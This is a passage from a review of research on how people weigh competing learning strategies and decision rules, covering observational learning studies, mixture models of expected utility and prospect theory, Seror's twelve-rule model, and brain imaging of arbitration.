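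Charpentier and colleagues had also expected people to rely less on their own experience when the size of rewards varied widely. A winning token was worth between 45 and 55 points in some blocks and between 1 and 99 in others. The wider range had no detectable effect. The data were about eight times as likely with no effect as with one in the first sample, and about five times as likely in the second. This makes sense if people track how well they can predict a win, because the range changed only how much a win was worth.

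However, people relied more on their own experience after a reward of more than 25 points. Reliability does not easily explain this, since an expert can predict a loss as accurately as a win. In most outcomes of 25 points or less, people won nothing, so they may have trusted their own experience more when it had just won them points.

### Can fixed weights explain the shift?

In the model that Charpentier and colleagues proposed, the weight of observation is:

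w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(observation) − R(own experience) + δ)))

Here R is the reliability of each source and δ is a built-in preference for observation. The reliability of observation falls from 1 to −1 as the error in predicting the other player's latest token grows. The reliability of a person's own experience is the scaled last reward minus the scaled last error.

Suppose δ is zero, an expected result gives an error of 0.2, and a surprising one gives 0.8. Observation gets a weight of 0.80 if the other player's token was expected and the participant's own token unexpectedly paid nothing. It gets a weight of 0.29 if the other player's token was surprising and the participant's own token paid 50 points as expected. The weights can change this much from one trial to the next because they depend only on the latest error from each source.

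But people can appear to change their weights without doing so. Suppose someone always gives their own experience and their observation of another player a weight of 0.5 each, and their experience alone would lead them to choose orange 30% of the time. When observation clearly favours orange, it alone would lead them to choose orange 90% of the time, so they choose it 60% of the time overall. When observation is less clear, that 90% might drop to 60%, and they would choose orange 45% of the time overall. They seem to switch from following the other player to following their own experience, but only because observation now favours orange less strongly.

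The overall fits did not show which account is right. In the second sample, moving weights scored 0.608 and fixed weights 0.607 on choices held out of the fitting, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Fixed weights did slightly better on a standard criterion, at 186.0 against 187.1 (lower is better). The results were just as close in the first sample.

Observing others influenced people's choices more when their own experience was unclear, which is the best evidence for moving weights. With fixed weights, observation should add the same amount to the probability of a choice however unclear their own experience is. This increase in influence was larger in people whose choices fit the moving-weight model best than in those whose choices fit fixed weights better. Some difference is expected, because the fits determined the groups.

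### Copying a choice or inferring a goal

Learning from another person can involve more than one expert. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) compared *imitation* (copying what someone did) with *emulation* (inferring what they want and choosing the best way to get it). They scanned 30 people, registered their methods and predictions in advance, and repeated the experiment with 30 more.

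In one experiment, participants watched videos of someone choosing between three slot machines, one of which was out of use on each trial. The machines gave green, red or blue tokens, and each displayed its proportions of the three colours. Only one colour was worth money, and the person in the video always knew which. Participants watched on two thirds of the trials and played on the rest. They never saw what the other person's tokens were worth, so they could not learn from that person's rewards. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review, treats learning from another person's rewards as a separate strategy.

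The changing choice of machines makes it possible to distinguish imitation from emulation. Suppose the proportions are:

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Right | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The other person chooses the right machine over the left one, which makes sense only if blue is the valuable colour. On the next trial the right machine is unavailable, and the person chooses the middle one over the left. The participant then chooses between the middle and right machines. A participant who copies the latest choice picks the middle machine, while one who has inferred the goal picks the right machine.

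The experiment varied how reliable each strategy was. In some blocks the valuable colour changed five times in 30 trials instead of once, which made the other person's choices less consistent and so a worse guide for imitation. In others the machines were more alike, with proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, which made it harder to choose a machine even for someone who knew the goal. In the fitted model, the average weight of emulation was 0.60 in the conditions that most favoured it and 0.47 in those that most favoured imitation. In the second group, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43.

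These weights come from a model that assumes they can change, and the study did not compare it with a blend whose weights were fixed. The study therefore gives good evidence that people used both strategies, but weaker evidence that they changed the balance between them. The 2024 experiment was a harder test because it included a fixed blend, which did about as well as one with changing weights.

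The brain scans also led to a change in the model. The original version compared the reliability of the two strategies, measuring imitation's by the latest error in predicting the other person's choice and emulation's by how clearly the inferred goal favoured one machine over the others. Brain activity related to emulation's reliability largely reappeared in the second group, but activity related to imitation's reliability did not. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty therefore tried a simpler model in which imitation copies only the latest available choice, and the weight given to each strategy depends on emulation's reliability alone. With fewer parameters, it predicted the choices of participants not used to fit it as well as the original did in the first group and slightly better in the second (76.2% against 74.9%).

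The abstract of the published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), describes control as shifting towards the more reliable strategy. In the revised model, however, people emulate when emulation seems reliable and otherwise imitate, regardless of how reliable imitation is. The effort of emulation could also explain the result, since emulation was least reliable when it was hardest to work out which machine to choose.

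In both groups, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, rose with the reliability of emulation. Lee and colleagues had linked the same area to the reliability of planning and habit. Activity also rose with the reliability of emulation in the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that responds when people think about what others want or believe, although the result on the right side narrowly missed significance in the second group.

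In the token task, people can also take a shortcut that requires no inference by choosing the colour the other player has just received. This works fairly well because that player is trying to get the better colour. In the 2024 model, someone who learns from observation at the highest possible rate does exactly this, so a good fit does not show that people infer the other player's goal. Wu, Charpentier and O'Doherty, in *Neuro-computational Mechanism of Reliability-based Arbitration between Observational and Experiential Learning*, tested the shortcut separately in a similar task with 32 people in a scanner. People used it alongside goal inference and their own rewards, and those who used it more inferred the goal less (correlation −0.61).

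The shortcut would also be consistent with a single learner. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* describes an account in which seeing someone else choose an option raises its value, much as a small reward would. One set of values could then combine the learner's own experience with others' choices, without any need to arbitrate between them.

A model with changing weights still fitted best in the study by Wu and colleagues. Activity linked to the inferred goal appeared in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, among other areas, while activity linked to values learned from experience appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These results suggest that the brain processes the two sources of information at least partly separately. Wu and colleagues had not yet found activity that tracked how reliable each source was, which arbitration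 also requires.

### Advice that may be misleading

Advice can also become less reliable because the adviser has a motive to deceive. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether a card would be blue or green. Before each of the 160 predictions, participants saw a short video of an adviser recommending a colour. The adviser had information that was right 80% of the time, but was paid to help in some phases and to mislead in others. Overall, the advice was correct 56% of the time.

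Participants could also learn from earlier cards, because one colour came up more often than the other for a while. The reliability of the advice and the odds of each colour changed on separate schedules, so either could be stable while the other was volatile. After each prediction, participants bet between one and ten points on it.

Here the weights depend on *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of a prediction. The model estimates how fast each source is changing and becomes less certain about a source that changes quickly. The weight of the advice is:

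w = ζπ(advice) / [ζπ(advice) + π(cards)]

The precision of each prediction is π, and ζ is a built-in preference for advice. When ζ is 1, advice with a precision of 6 gets a weight of 0.60 against cards with a precision of 4. The typical fitted ζ was about 2.8, which raises the weight to 0.81. People therefore favoured the advice even when it was no more precise than their own experience.

People followed the advice less and bet less when it was volatile. They bet more when the model gave the advice more weight. The bets provide a second measure of how people judged their information, although Diaconescu and colleagues fitted the model to both the bets and the choices. The analysis included 38 of the 48 people recruited and excluded the rest, mainly because of equipment failures.

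The study compared nine models, each of which either weighted the sources by precision or used only one of them. None blended the sources with fixed weights, so the precision model's success is good evidence that people combine the sources but weaker evidence that they change the weights. In this study, too, an unclear source has less influence even when the weights are fixed, because its predictions are closer to 50%.

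In the brain scans, activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in a midbrain region rich in dopamine cells rose as weight shifted towards the participant's own experience. Activity in the amygdala and in lower parts of the frontal lobe rose as weight shifted towards the advice. Since the two weights sum to one, these are opposite responses to a single quantity, so they do not by themselves show that the brain has a separate arbitrator for each source.

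One area that responded to advice, in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, overlapped with the area Lee and colleagues had found. This fits the idea of a shared mechanism, but the area tracked the weight of one source in this study and the reliability of the experts in the earlier one. Diaconescu and colleagues had no non-social source for comparison, so the pattern for advice might apply to any indirect source of information.

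The weights can also depend on what people hear about a source in advance. In *Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior*, people learned differently from another person depending on whether experimenters had described that person's ability as high or low. Such a description can serve as a prior weight in the gate.

### Not everyone arbitrates

The model that best describes a group may not describe many of its members. In the study of advice, the winning model had an exceedance probability of 0.99, so it was almost certainly the most common of the nine, but it described only an estimated 63% of the population. Another 18% were better described by simpler or more idealised versions of precision weighting, and 19% by models that used only the advice or only the cards.

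Charpentier and colleagues found even more variety in the token task. They compared five models and assigned each participant to the one with the highest probability for that person:

| Best model for the participant | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that shift with reliability | 26 (21%) | 131 (27%) |
| Fixed mixture | 14 (11%) | 160 (32%) |
| Own experience only | 21 (17%) | 24 (5%) |
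| Observation only | 40 (32%) | 95 (19%) |
| No relevant learning | 25 (20%) | 83 (17%) |

The non-learners had habits such as favouring one colour or one side of the screen. Many studies exclude such people for poor performance, which makes the remaining sample look more uniform. The group with shifting weights learned fastest after the better colour changed, and their strategy also produced the fastest learning in simulations.

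These shares changed a lot between the two samples, which is a reason to be careful with them. The proportion with a fixed mixture almost tripled, while the proportion using only their own experience fell by more than two thirds. Charpentier and colleagues checked that their method could recover the right model from simulated data, but they tested it on groups of 100 simulated players who all used the same model, which is much easier than classifying one person from 160 choices.

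The groups may also be less distinct than the table suggests. In the shifting-weight model, a given change in reliability has the same effect on everyone's weight, before the built-in preference is applied. If the model multiplied the difference in reliability by a number that could vary between people, a value of zero would give a fixed mixture and a value of one would give the original model. Someone with a value of 0.4 would arbitrate weakly, but the five-model comparison would have to put them in one group or the other. The results are therefore good evidence that people differ in how much they arbitrate, but do not establish that there are five kinds of people. Economists who fit population mixtures to choices between gambles face the same question about their groups.

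Charpentier and colleagues also tested whether the groups differed in psychological traits, using questionnaires from 568 people across the two samples. The overall relationship between group and trait scores was small, accounting for about 1.7% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The clearest differences concerned autism traits and one part of trait anxiety, mainly disturbing or obsessive thoughts:

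- Non-learners scored 0.51 standard deviations higher on autism traits than people with a fixed mixture.
- People who used only observation scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on autism traits than people with a fixed mixture.
- People with shifting weights scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on this part of anxiety than non-learners.

These differences remained after adjustment for age, gender, education and cognitive ability. The link with anxiety was the opposite of what earlier research suggested, which is that anxious people often have trouble adapting to changes in uncertainty. The link also disappeared when the analysis used the total score on the standard trait anxiety questionnaire. The questionnaires measure traits in the general population, so the results do not show how people with a diagnosis would perform.

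The results for non-learners are especially hard to interpret, because someone might fail to learn from lack of motivation or limited working memory. Inattentive people may also fill in questionnaires carelessly, which could create a link between poor learning and trait scores, although the questionnaires included three questions to catch this. Charpentier and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They had to combine both samples, so it still needs replication in new participants, whereas their main behavioural findings appeared in each sample separately.

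## Large collections of choices between gambles

Most studies of gambles show people the payoffs and probabilities, whereas people in the learning experiments had to find out what their options were worth. For example, someone might choose between $14 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $10 with a probability of 90%. There are no past errors on such a choice from which to estimate each expert's reliability, so the experts' weights depend instead on features of the gambles, such as the size of the worst payoff, or on who is choosing.

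Many of these models build on two theories. According to *expected utility theory*, people choose the gamble with the highest average utility (the subjective value of an amount of money), counting each outcome in proportion to its probability. According to *prospect theory*, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The value of a gamble is then:

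V = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) in expected utility theory

V = Σ h(pᵢ) u(xᵢ) in prospect theory

Here xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ is its probability, u turns payoffs into utilities and h distorts the probabilities.

### Shares of choices and shares of people

Economists used to compare the two theories and keep whichever explained more of the data. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, objected that when the two perform similarly, the rejected theory may still explain many of the choices. They used a *finite mixture model*, in which each observation comes from one of a fixed number of processes, each with its own probability.

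Harrison and Rutström's 158 participants each chose one gamble from each of 60 pairs. In one version of the experiment, the prizes were $0, $5, $10 and $15. In another, people first received $15 and the prizes were losses of up to $15, so they could end up with the same amounts. A third version mixed gains and losses. Someone who follows expected utility theory, as Harrison and Rutström specify it, cares only about the final amount and chooses the same way in the first two versions, while someone who follows prospect theory, with the initial $15 as the reference point, may choose differently.

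The model gives the whole set of choices this probability, or *likelihood*:

L = Πₙ Πₜ [s f(cₙₜ) + (1 − s) g(cₙₜ)]

Here cₙₜ is person n's choice on pair t, f and g are the probabilities of that choice under expected utility theory and prospect theory, and s is the share of choices attributed to expected utility theory. Fitting the model means finding the value of s and the parameters of both theories that maximize L. Harrison and Rutström found that each theory accounted for a substantial share of the 9,311 choices.

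This formula lets the theory change from one choice to the next, even within one person. The alternative is to assign each person to one theory for the whole experiment:

L = Πₙ [s Πₜ f(cₙₜ) + (1 − s) Πₜ g(cₙₜ)]

Here s is a share of people. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) used a finite mixture model to sort people into types in three experiments, two Swiss and one Chinese. In all three, roughly 80% of people distorted probabilities significantly. The other 20% treated probabilities almost as they are and chose roughly whatever paid more on average. Expected utility theory also lets people dislike risk, so this 20% is not an estimate of how many people follow it.

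Bruhin and colleagues could assign people to one type or the other with a probability close to one, but this isn't evidence that each person sticks to one way of choosing. Suppose expected utility theory and prospect theory disagree on 50 choices, and each gives a probability of 0.8 to the option it favours. Someone who follows expected utility theory on 30 of these choices and prospect theory on the other 20 will, on average, pick the option that expected utility theory favours 30 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 28 times, and the other option 22 times. If both types are equally likely beforehand, those counts give odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, that this person is an expected utility type, although they used prospect theory 40% of the time.

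A model that mixes over choices would fit this person better. So would a noisier model in which the person uses expected utility theory for every choice but picks the option with the higher expected utility only 56% of the time. The estimated shares therefore depend on the model's assumptions about noise, as well as on whether it mixes over choices or people.

Allowing for a mixture can also change conclusions about people's attitudes to risk. Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor fitted expected utility theory and prospect theory to data from field experiments in developing countries. When they fitted either theory alone, people seemed to avoid risk. When they fitted both together, people who followed expected utility theory avoided risk while those who followed prospect theory sought it, so a policy designed for the average person would have suited neither group.

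The shares in a mixture always sum to one, even if none of the theories describes people well, so a large share for prospect theory means only that it did better than the other theories in the model. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout concluded that the best-known modern version of prospect theory would have to explain their data much better before anyone should take it seriously.

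### A network that mixes parts of theories

For a long time, researchers had too few gambles to learn a gate from data. In a 2015 competition, models trained on 90 pairs of gambles and then predicted choices on new pairs. Ho and Griffiths (2021) recount in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that the models psychologists and economists had built tended to beat standard machine learning.

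Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected a dataset known as choices13k for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They analysed 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. For each pair, the models predicted the proportion of choices that went to each gamble.

Peterson and colleagues did not choose a formula for utility in advance. They trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the choices, while keeping the rest of expected utility theory fixed. They did the same for prospect theory, where the network also learned how people distort probabilities. At the other extreme, an unconstrained network received all the payoffs and probabilities and could combine them in any way. The following table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble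 people would choose more often:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network did better than prospect theory largely because it could let the value of one gamble depend on the other. The *mixture of theories* adds this dependence in a form that is easier to interpret. It has two utility functions and two ways of treating probabilities, and it learns all four from the data. It also has two gates, each of which sees both gambles. The value of a gamble is:

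V = Σ [a u₁(xᵢ) + (1 − a) u₂(xᵢ)] × [b h₁(pᵢ) + (1 − b) h₂(pᵢ)]

One gate sets a, and the other sets b. The gates mix parts of theories rather than whole theories, despite the model's name. The learned function u₁ weights gains and losses equally, while u₂ gives losses more weight. The learned function h₁ leaves probabilities unchanged, while h₂ exaggerates small ones. Expected utility theory corresponds to u₁ with h₁, and prospect theory to u₂ with h₂, but the gates can produce any combination.

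Suppose a coin toss wins $12 or loses $10, and declining it pays nothing. If u₁ equals the amount of money, the toss is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 1. If u₂ counts losses double, the toss is worth 6 − 10 = −4. When each function has a weight of one half, the value is −1.5 and most people should decline. The toss has a negative value when u₂ has more than a fifth of the weight.

The gate for utility relied mostly on the best payoff, the worst payoff and how much the payoffs varied, while the gate for probabilities relied mostly on the worst payoff and the number of losses. The model did about as well when the gates received only the payoffs, so the probabilities seem to matter little for which functions apply. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model uses a separate rule, which predicts that a fixed proportion of choices will go to the worse gamble.

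The mixture of theories predicted choices about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data to do so. This is good evidence that a few familiar functions, weighted by context, capture most of what such a network can learn from these gambles. The improvement over prospect theory is modest, though, at 1.8 percentage points, which would come to about 180 of the 9,831 pairs.

### Twelve rules with nothing to adjust

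In the mixture of theories, both the gates and the functions they mix are flexible, so it is hard to tell which of them accounts for a good prediction. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, fixed the experts in advance and let only the gate learn. The experts are twelve simple rules, each of which picks one gamble or makes no recommendation. They have no adjustable parameters. The table shows what each rule picks when the left option is $14 for certain and the right option is the gamble that pays $60 or $10:

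| Rule | Pick |
|---|---|
| Higher worst payoff | $14 |
| Higher best payoff | Gamble |
| Higher midpoint between best and worst payoff | Gamble |
| Higher most likely payoff | $14 |
| Better payoff in the most striking contrast | Gamble |
| Better payoff in the second most striking contrast | $14 |
| Less regret by every standard | None |
| Lower median regret | $14 |
| Smaller drop below the most likely payoff | None |
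| Smaller second-largest drop below the most likely payoff | None |
| Always left | $14 |
| Always right | Gamble |

The first rule compares the worst payoffs, which are $14 and $10, and picks the $14.

The rule about the most striking contrast, which Seror calls *salience*, compares the best and worst payoffs of one option with those of the other. The contrast between payoffs x and y is |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + 1). For $10 and $14 it is 4/25 = 0.16, and for $60 and $14 it is 46/75 = 0.61. The second contrast is larger, so the choice depends only on $60 against $14, which favors the gamble.

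The first regret rule compares options by how much better the other one might have turned out. Someone who takes the gamble has a 90% chance of regretting it by $4, while someone who takes the $14 has a 10% chance of regretting it by $46. The gamble is more likely to lead to regret, but the $14 can lead to greater regret. Neither option is better on both counts, so the rule doesn't favor either.

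The gate gives each rule a score based on twelve features of the pair, including the differences between the gambles in average, best and worst payoff. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The model then drops the rules that make no recommendation and rescales the rest:

P(left) = total weight of the rules that pick left / total weight of the rules that pick either side

Suppose the model contained only the three rules just described, with weights of 0.3 for the worst payoff, 0.2 for salience and 0.5 for regret. The regret rule drops out, so the probability of choosing the gamble is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%. Each rule is deterministic, so all the randomness in this model comes from which rule applies.

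Seror estimates the weights from gambles on which the rules disagree. With three rules, X, Y and Z, two pairs of gambles can be enough if they have the same features, so that the gate gives the rules the same weights for both. Suppose that on the first pair, X and Y pick left and Z picks right. If 70% of choices go left, Z has a weight of 0.3. On the second pair, only X picks left. If 50% of choices go left, X has a weight of 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for Y. A pair on which all three rules agree gives no information about the weights. With twelve rules, the calculation needs at least eleven suitable pairs for each set of features.

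In choices13k, almost no two pairs have the same features, so Seror sorted similar pairs into 50 groups and treated the pairs in each group as if their features were identical. The method needed 12 groups with enough disagreement to determine all the weights, and 41 met this requirement. The calculation also assumes a simple relation between the features and the weights. A statistical test rejected this relation for nine of the eleven rules it covered, so the exact weights should be treated with some caution.

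### When the weights change

In the main estimates, the salience rule had the largest average weight of any rule that uses the payoffs, at 9.4%. The first regret rule followed at 7.4%, and the most likely payoff rule at 6.0%. The rule about the second most striking contrast had a weight of only about 4%, but removing it increased the prediction error more than removing any other rule.

The weights also changed with the gambles. When each option was better in some respects and worse in others, the regret rule lost almost all its weight, while more weight went to salience and the two rules that ignore the payoffs. The regret rule also lost weight when one option was much riskier than the other. Still, complicated gambles may differ from simple ones in other ways that affect how people choose.

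Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, avoided this problem by changing how they presented a choice without changing the choice itself. Their 2,640 participants acted as suppliers and decided which of two customers should receive a promotion that would make them more likely to buy. Everyone saw each customer's chance of buying before and after the promotion. A randomly chosen half also saw the resulting probabilities of making zero, one or two sales, which the others could have calculated from the chances they were shown.

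People who were not shown the odds of total sales relied mainly on how likely the chosen customer was to buy and how much the promotion helped. Those who saw the odds relied less on these figures, and the best description of their choices combined the figures with a prospect-theory valuation of the odds. The weights therefore depend partly on what information is on the screen, and a gate whose only inputs are payoffs and probabilities would not account for this. Showing the odds did not lead people to choose options that paid more on average.

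### Half of the weight ignores the payoffs

The rules "always left" and "always right" had average weights of 28% and 26%. Taken literally, these weights mean that more than half of the choices in choices13k did not depend on the payoffs. Seror interprets this as substantial inattention among people recruited online, but adds that the weights on these two rules may also reflect errors that the other ten rules cannot explain.

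The second explanation is plausible because the two rules together act much like random noise. With the average weights, even if all ten other rules picked left, the model would predict that only 74% of choices go left. Anything that splits people's choices, such as a close decision or different tastes, can therefore look like inattention. When Seror estimated the weights from disagreements between rules, the two rules received only 23% of the weight, while salience rose to 23% and the best payoff to 17%.

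Most of the model's accuracy also depends on these two rules. Seror measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted and observed proportions of choices. The full model had an error of 0.0117, compared with 0.0222 for neural expected utility. Without the two rules, its error rose to 0.0201, which removed about four fifths of its advantage. This comparison is slightly unfair to the ten-rule model, because neural expected utility has its own parameter for noise and the ten remaining rules have no way to represent it. Still, the result means the twelve-rule model's good fit is only weak evidence that people use those particular rules.

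### Fit and transfer

Seror compared the twelve-rule model with the networks of Peterson and colleagues, first on pairs from choices13k that were not used in training. The mixture of theories had a slightly lower error, 0.0114 against 0.0117 for the twelve-rule model. Both errors correspond to missing the observed proportion by about 11 percentage points, compared with 15 for neural expected utility.

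By this measure, the twelve-rule model closes 97% of the gap between neural expected utility and the mixture of theories. A method that combines many decision trees, using the features of the gambles and the rules' picks, had a lower error than either mixture, at 0.0096. The twelve-rule model closes about 83% of the gap between neural expected utility and this method. The trees provide no weights to interpret, but their lower error means that both mixtures still miss some regular pattern in the choices.

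Seror then tested how easily the models can fit meaningless patterns by shuffling the observed proportions among the gambles and retraining the models. The twelve-rule model fitted the shuffled data no better than a constant model, which predicts the same proportion for every gamble. The mixture of theories reduced the error on its shuffled training data to about a fifth of the constant model's error. A model that can fit meaningless patterns this well may also learn quirks of one dataset that do not recur in others.

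Seror applied the trained models, without further adjustment, to 180 pairs of gambles from a 2018 competition. The data cover 686 people and 354,400 choices.

| Model | Error on choices13k | Error on the 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | 0.0222 | 0.0318 |
| Neural prospect theory | 0.0206 | 0.0325 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.0134 | 0.0173 |
| Twelve-rule model | 0.0117 | 0.0148 |
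| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 | 0.0943 |

The mixture of theories went from the best of these models to by far the worst. Its squared error on individual choices was 0.271, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The twelve-rule model's error was 0.195.

Simpler models did not consistently transfer better in the table. The unconstrained network, the most flexible model there, came second on the new data, ahead of the much simpler neural expected utility. The mixture of theories must therefore have done poorly for a more specific reason. Seror ran it with a separate software library, so a difference in implementation might have contributed. Until someone repeats the test, the result is better evidence for the twelve-rule model than against mixtures of theories.

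Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found that larger models can even transfer better. They trained language models of different sizes on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. On new participants in those experiments, the eight models they mainly compared performed almost equally well, with scores differing by at most 0.028. On 18 new experiments, the scores differed by up to 0.244, and the larger models did clearly better. As in Seror's test, large differences between the models appeared only on unfamiliar material.

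In the 2018 competition, described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), teams trained models on 210 choice problems and predicted choices on 60 new ones. The winning model combined machine learning with the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST. BEAST is also a kind of mixture, which adds the results of four kinds of mental simulation to a gamble's average payoff. Of the 20 submissions, the only one that used no behavioural theory came 16th. With the much larger choices13k dataset, the unconstrained network overtook BEAST. Theory-based experts therefore seem to help most when there is too little data to learn the patterns from scratch.

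### What proportions of choices cannot show

The models in Seror's comparison predict proportions of choices. As in the restaurant example, the same proportion can arise whether everyone switches between rules or different people use different rules. Seror accepts that the two cases cannot be told apart in choices13k without separate records for each person, and describes the weights as properties of the population.

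The changes in the weights are limited evidence that some people use different rules for different gambles. If each person always used the same rule, and similar groups saw the simple and the complicated gambles, the share of people using each rule would be the same for both. But this reasoning assumes that the twelve rules include the ones people actually use. If everyone instead applied expected utility theory and made more mistakes on complicated gambles, the proportion choosing each gamble would move towards 50%. The model would then put more weight on "always left" and "always right", even though nobody had changed their strategy.

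Repeated choices by the same person could show whether people keep to one rule, though not whether they blend rules or pick one for each choice. But many of the repeated choices in the datasets come with feedback about what each gamble paid. Seror kept only the problems with feedback because those had more choices each. Plonsky and colleagues note that feedback strongly affects choices between gambles, even though people learn nothing new from it if they understand and believe the stated odds. Someone who repeats a choice may be using the same rule again or responding to a recent win. With feedback, people could also have been tracking how well their rules had worked, as the reliability models predict, but Seror's gate can't detect this because its only input is the gambles.

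Peterson and colleagues fitted the mixture of theories to individual participants. Its average squared error on their choices not used for fitting was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a version of prospect theory fitted in the same way. The mixture thus describes individuals, not just the group average, slightly better than prospect theory alone. But its gates let a person's sensitivity to losses vary smoothly from one pair of gambles to the next, so a single valuation that depends on context would fit just as well as two experts that compete for control.

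## Brain imaging

In many studies, a blend of experts and a single adaptable rule fit people's choices about equally well. Choices also cannot show whether people use a constant blend of experts or pick one expert anew on each trial. Brain scans offer another kind of evidence. If people weight experts by their reliability, activity somewhere in the brain should vary with those reliabilities, and activity related to an option's value should depend on how the experts combine.

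### How researchers compare a model with a scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells with a delay of several seconds. Researchers fit a model to a person's choices, which gives a number for every trial, such as the reliability of the planner. They place each number at the time of its trial and smooth the series to imitate the slow response of the blood. Then they use regression to test whether the signal at each point in the brain varies with the series. If the planner's reliability is 0.2 on one trial and 0.8 on another, and the regression coefficient is 2, the predicted signal is 1.2 units higher on the second trial. An area matches the model if its coefficients are consistently positive or consistently negative across participants.

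Such a match is a correlation, because the experimenter has not changed the area's activity to test the effect on choices. The area may compute the reliability, receive it from elsewhere, or respond to something that varies with it, such as how confident the person feels.

### Signals for the reliability of planning and habit

Lee and colleagues scanned 22 people during a token task like the one Kim and colleagues later used. Here too, the next screen was easier to predict in some blocks than in others, so the planner's reliability varied. In some blocks, only one kind of token paid on a given trial, so the right choices depended on the current goal and planning had an advantage. In other blocks, every token paid, and stored values worked well.

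Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex (at the very front of the brain) varied with the reliability of both systems and with the result of comparing the two. An arbitrator would need all of this information, so this is the most direct support from brain scans for the 2021 proposal's claim that control depends on relative reliability.

Lee and colleagues also measured *connectivity*, which is how closely the activity of two areas rises and falls together. As the model gave more control to the planner, connectivity decreased between the arbitration areas and the areas that value actions by habit. The researchers suggest that the arbitrator shifts control to the planner by inhibiting the habit system. That would make sense if habit is the default, because stored values are always available and planning would require keeping them from determining the choice.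 But connectivity doesn't show the direction of influence. The scans would look the same if the habit areas influenced the frontal areas, or if some other area influenced both.

The scans of Kim and colleagues again showed reliability signals in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, but the signals there best matched the larger of the two reliabilities. This is a problem for the idea that the signal sets the weights, because the larger reliability indicates how good the best expert is but not which expert that is. If the planner's reliability is 0.8 and the habit learner's is 0.3, the larger one is 0.8. If the values are swapped, it is still 0.8, although control should now go to habit.

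A brain area that responds only to the larger of the two reliabilities can also appear to track both. If the two reliabilities vary independently and by similar amounts, the larger one correlates at about 0.6 with each of them. This overlap remains even when the two reliabilities are only weakly correlated with each other, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, where the correlation was below 0.3.

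*Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021), a third study with the same kind of model, scanned 28 people and again found activity that varied with the larger reliability. The planner's state prediction errors appeared in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, while reward prediction errors appeared in the ventral striatum. These separate locations are good evidence that people learn about situations and rewards at least partly separately. They are weaker evidence for arbitration, since one system could learn from both kinds of error. The later studies show that the original matches are repeatable, but they use the same model, so they do not test other explanations of the signals.

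### Colour, motion or both

Lee's model assumes that people blend the values from planning and habit. Wunderlich, Beierholm and colleagues (2011), in *The human prefrontal cortex mediates integration of potential causes behind observed outcomes*, tested whether people blend at all. They scanned 16 students who chose between an upper and a lower option on each trial. Each option had a colour (red or green) and dots that moved left or right. Only one dimension, colour or motion, mattered at a time, and one colour or direction was correct. Choosing the option with the correct feature won 25 cents 80% of the time and lost 25 cents otherwise, while choosing the other option won 20% of the time. The correct feature changed often, and the dimension that mattered changed less often.

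Participants knew all this except for the exact probabilities and the timing of the changes, and they practised beforehand. The task was still difficult, and they chose the correct option 60% of the time over an average of 294 trials.

Wunderlich and colleagues compared two ways of choosing. In the *attention-gating* model, a person decides whether colour or motion is more likely to matter and ignores the other. In the *integration* model, the person blends them:

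V(upper) = w × V(its colour) + (1 − w) × V(its direction)

Here w is the weight of colour, which depends on how well colour has predicted rewards compared with motion. Suppose the upper option is green with dots moving left, the weight of colour is 0.6, green has a value of 0.2 and left has a value of −0.6. Red and right have the opposite values, −0.2 and 0.6. Someone who attends only to colour prefers the upper option. Someone who integrates both features gives it a value of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.12 and prefers the lower one, because the evidence about direction is stronger even though direction is less likely to matter.

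The integration model fitted the choices of all 16 people better, and for 13 of them the odds in its favour were more than 20 to 1. It also outperformed both a fully Bayesian model that updated beliefs differently and simpler models that ignored the structure of the task.

The scans also supported the integrated value, though less strongly. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, rose with the value of the better option. The integrated value matched this activity better than the attention-gated value did in an estimated 74% of people, with an exceedance probability of 0.98. Wunderlich and colleagues made the comparison fairer to the attention-gating model by centring the region they analysed on the point where that model had matched activity best.

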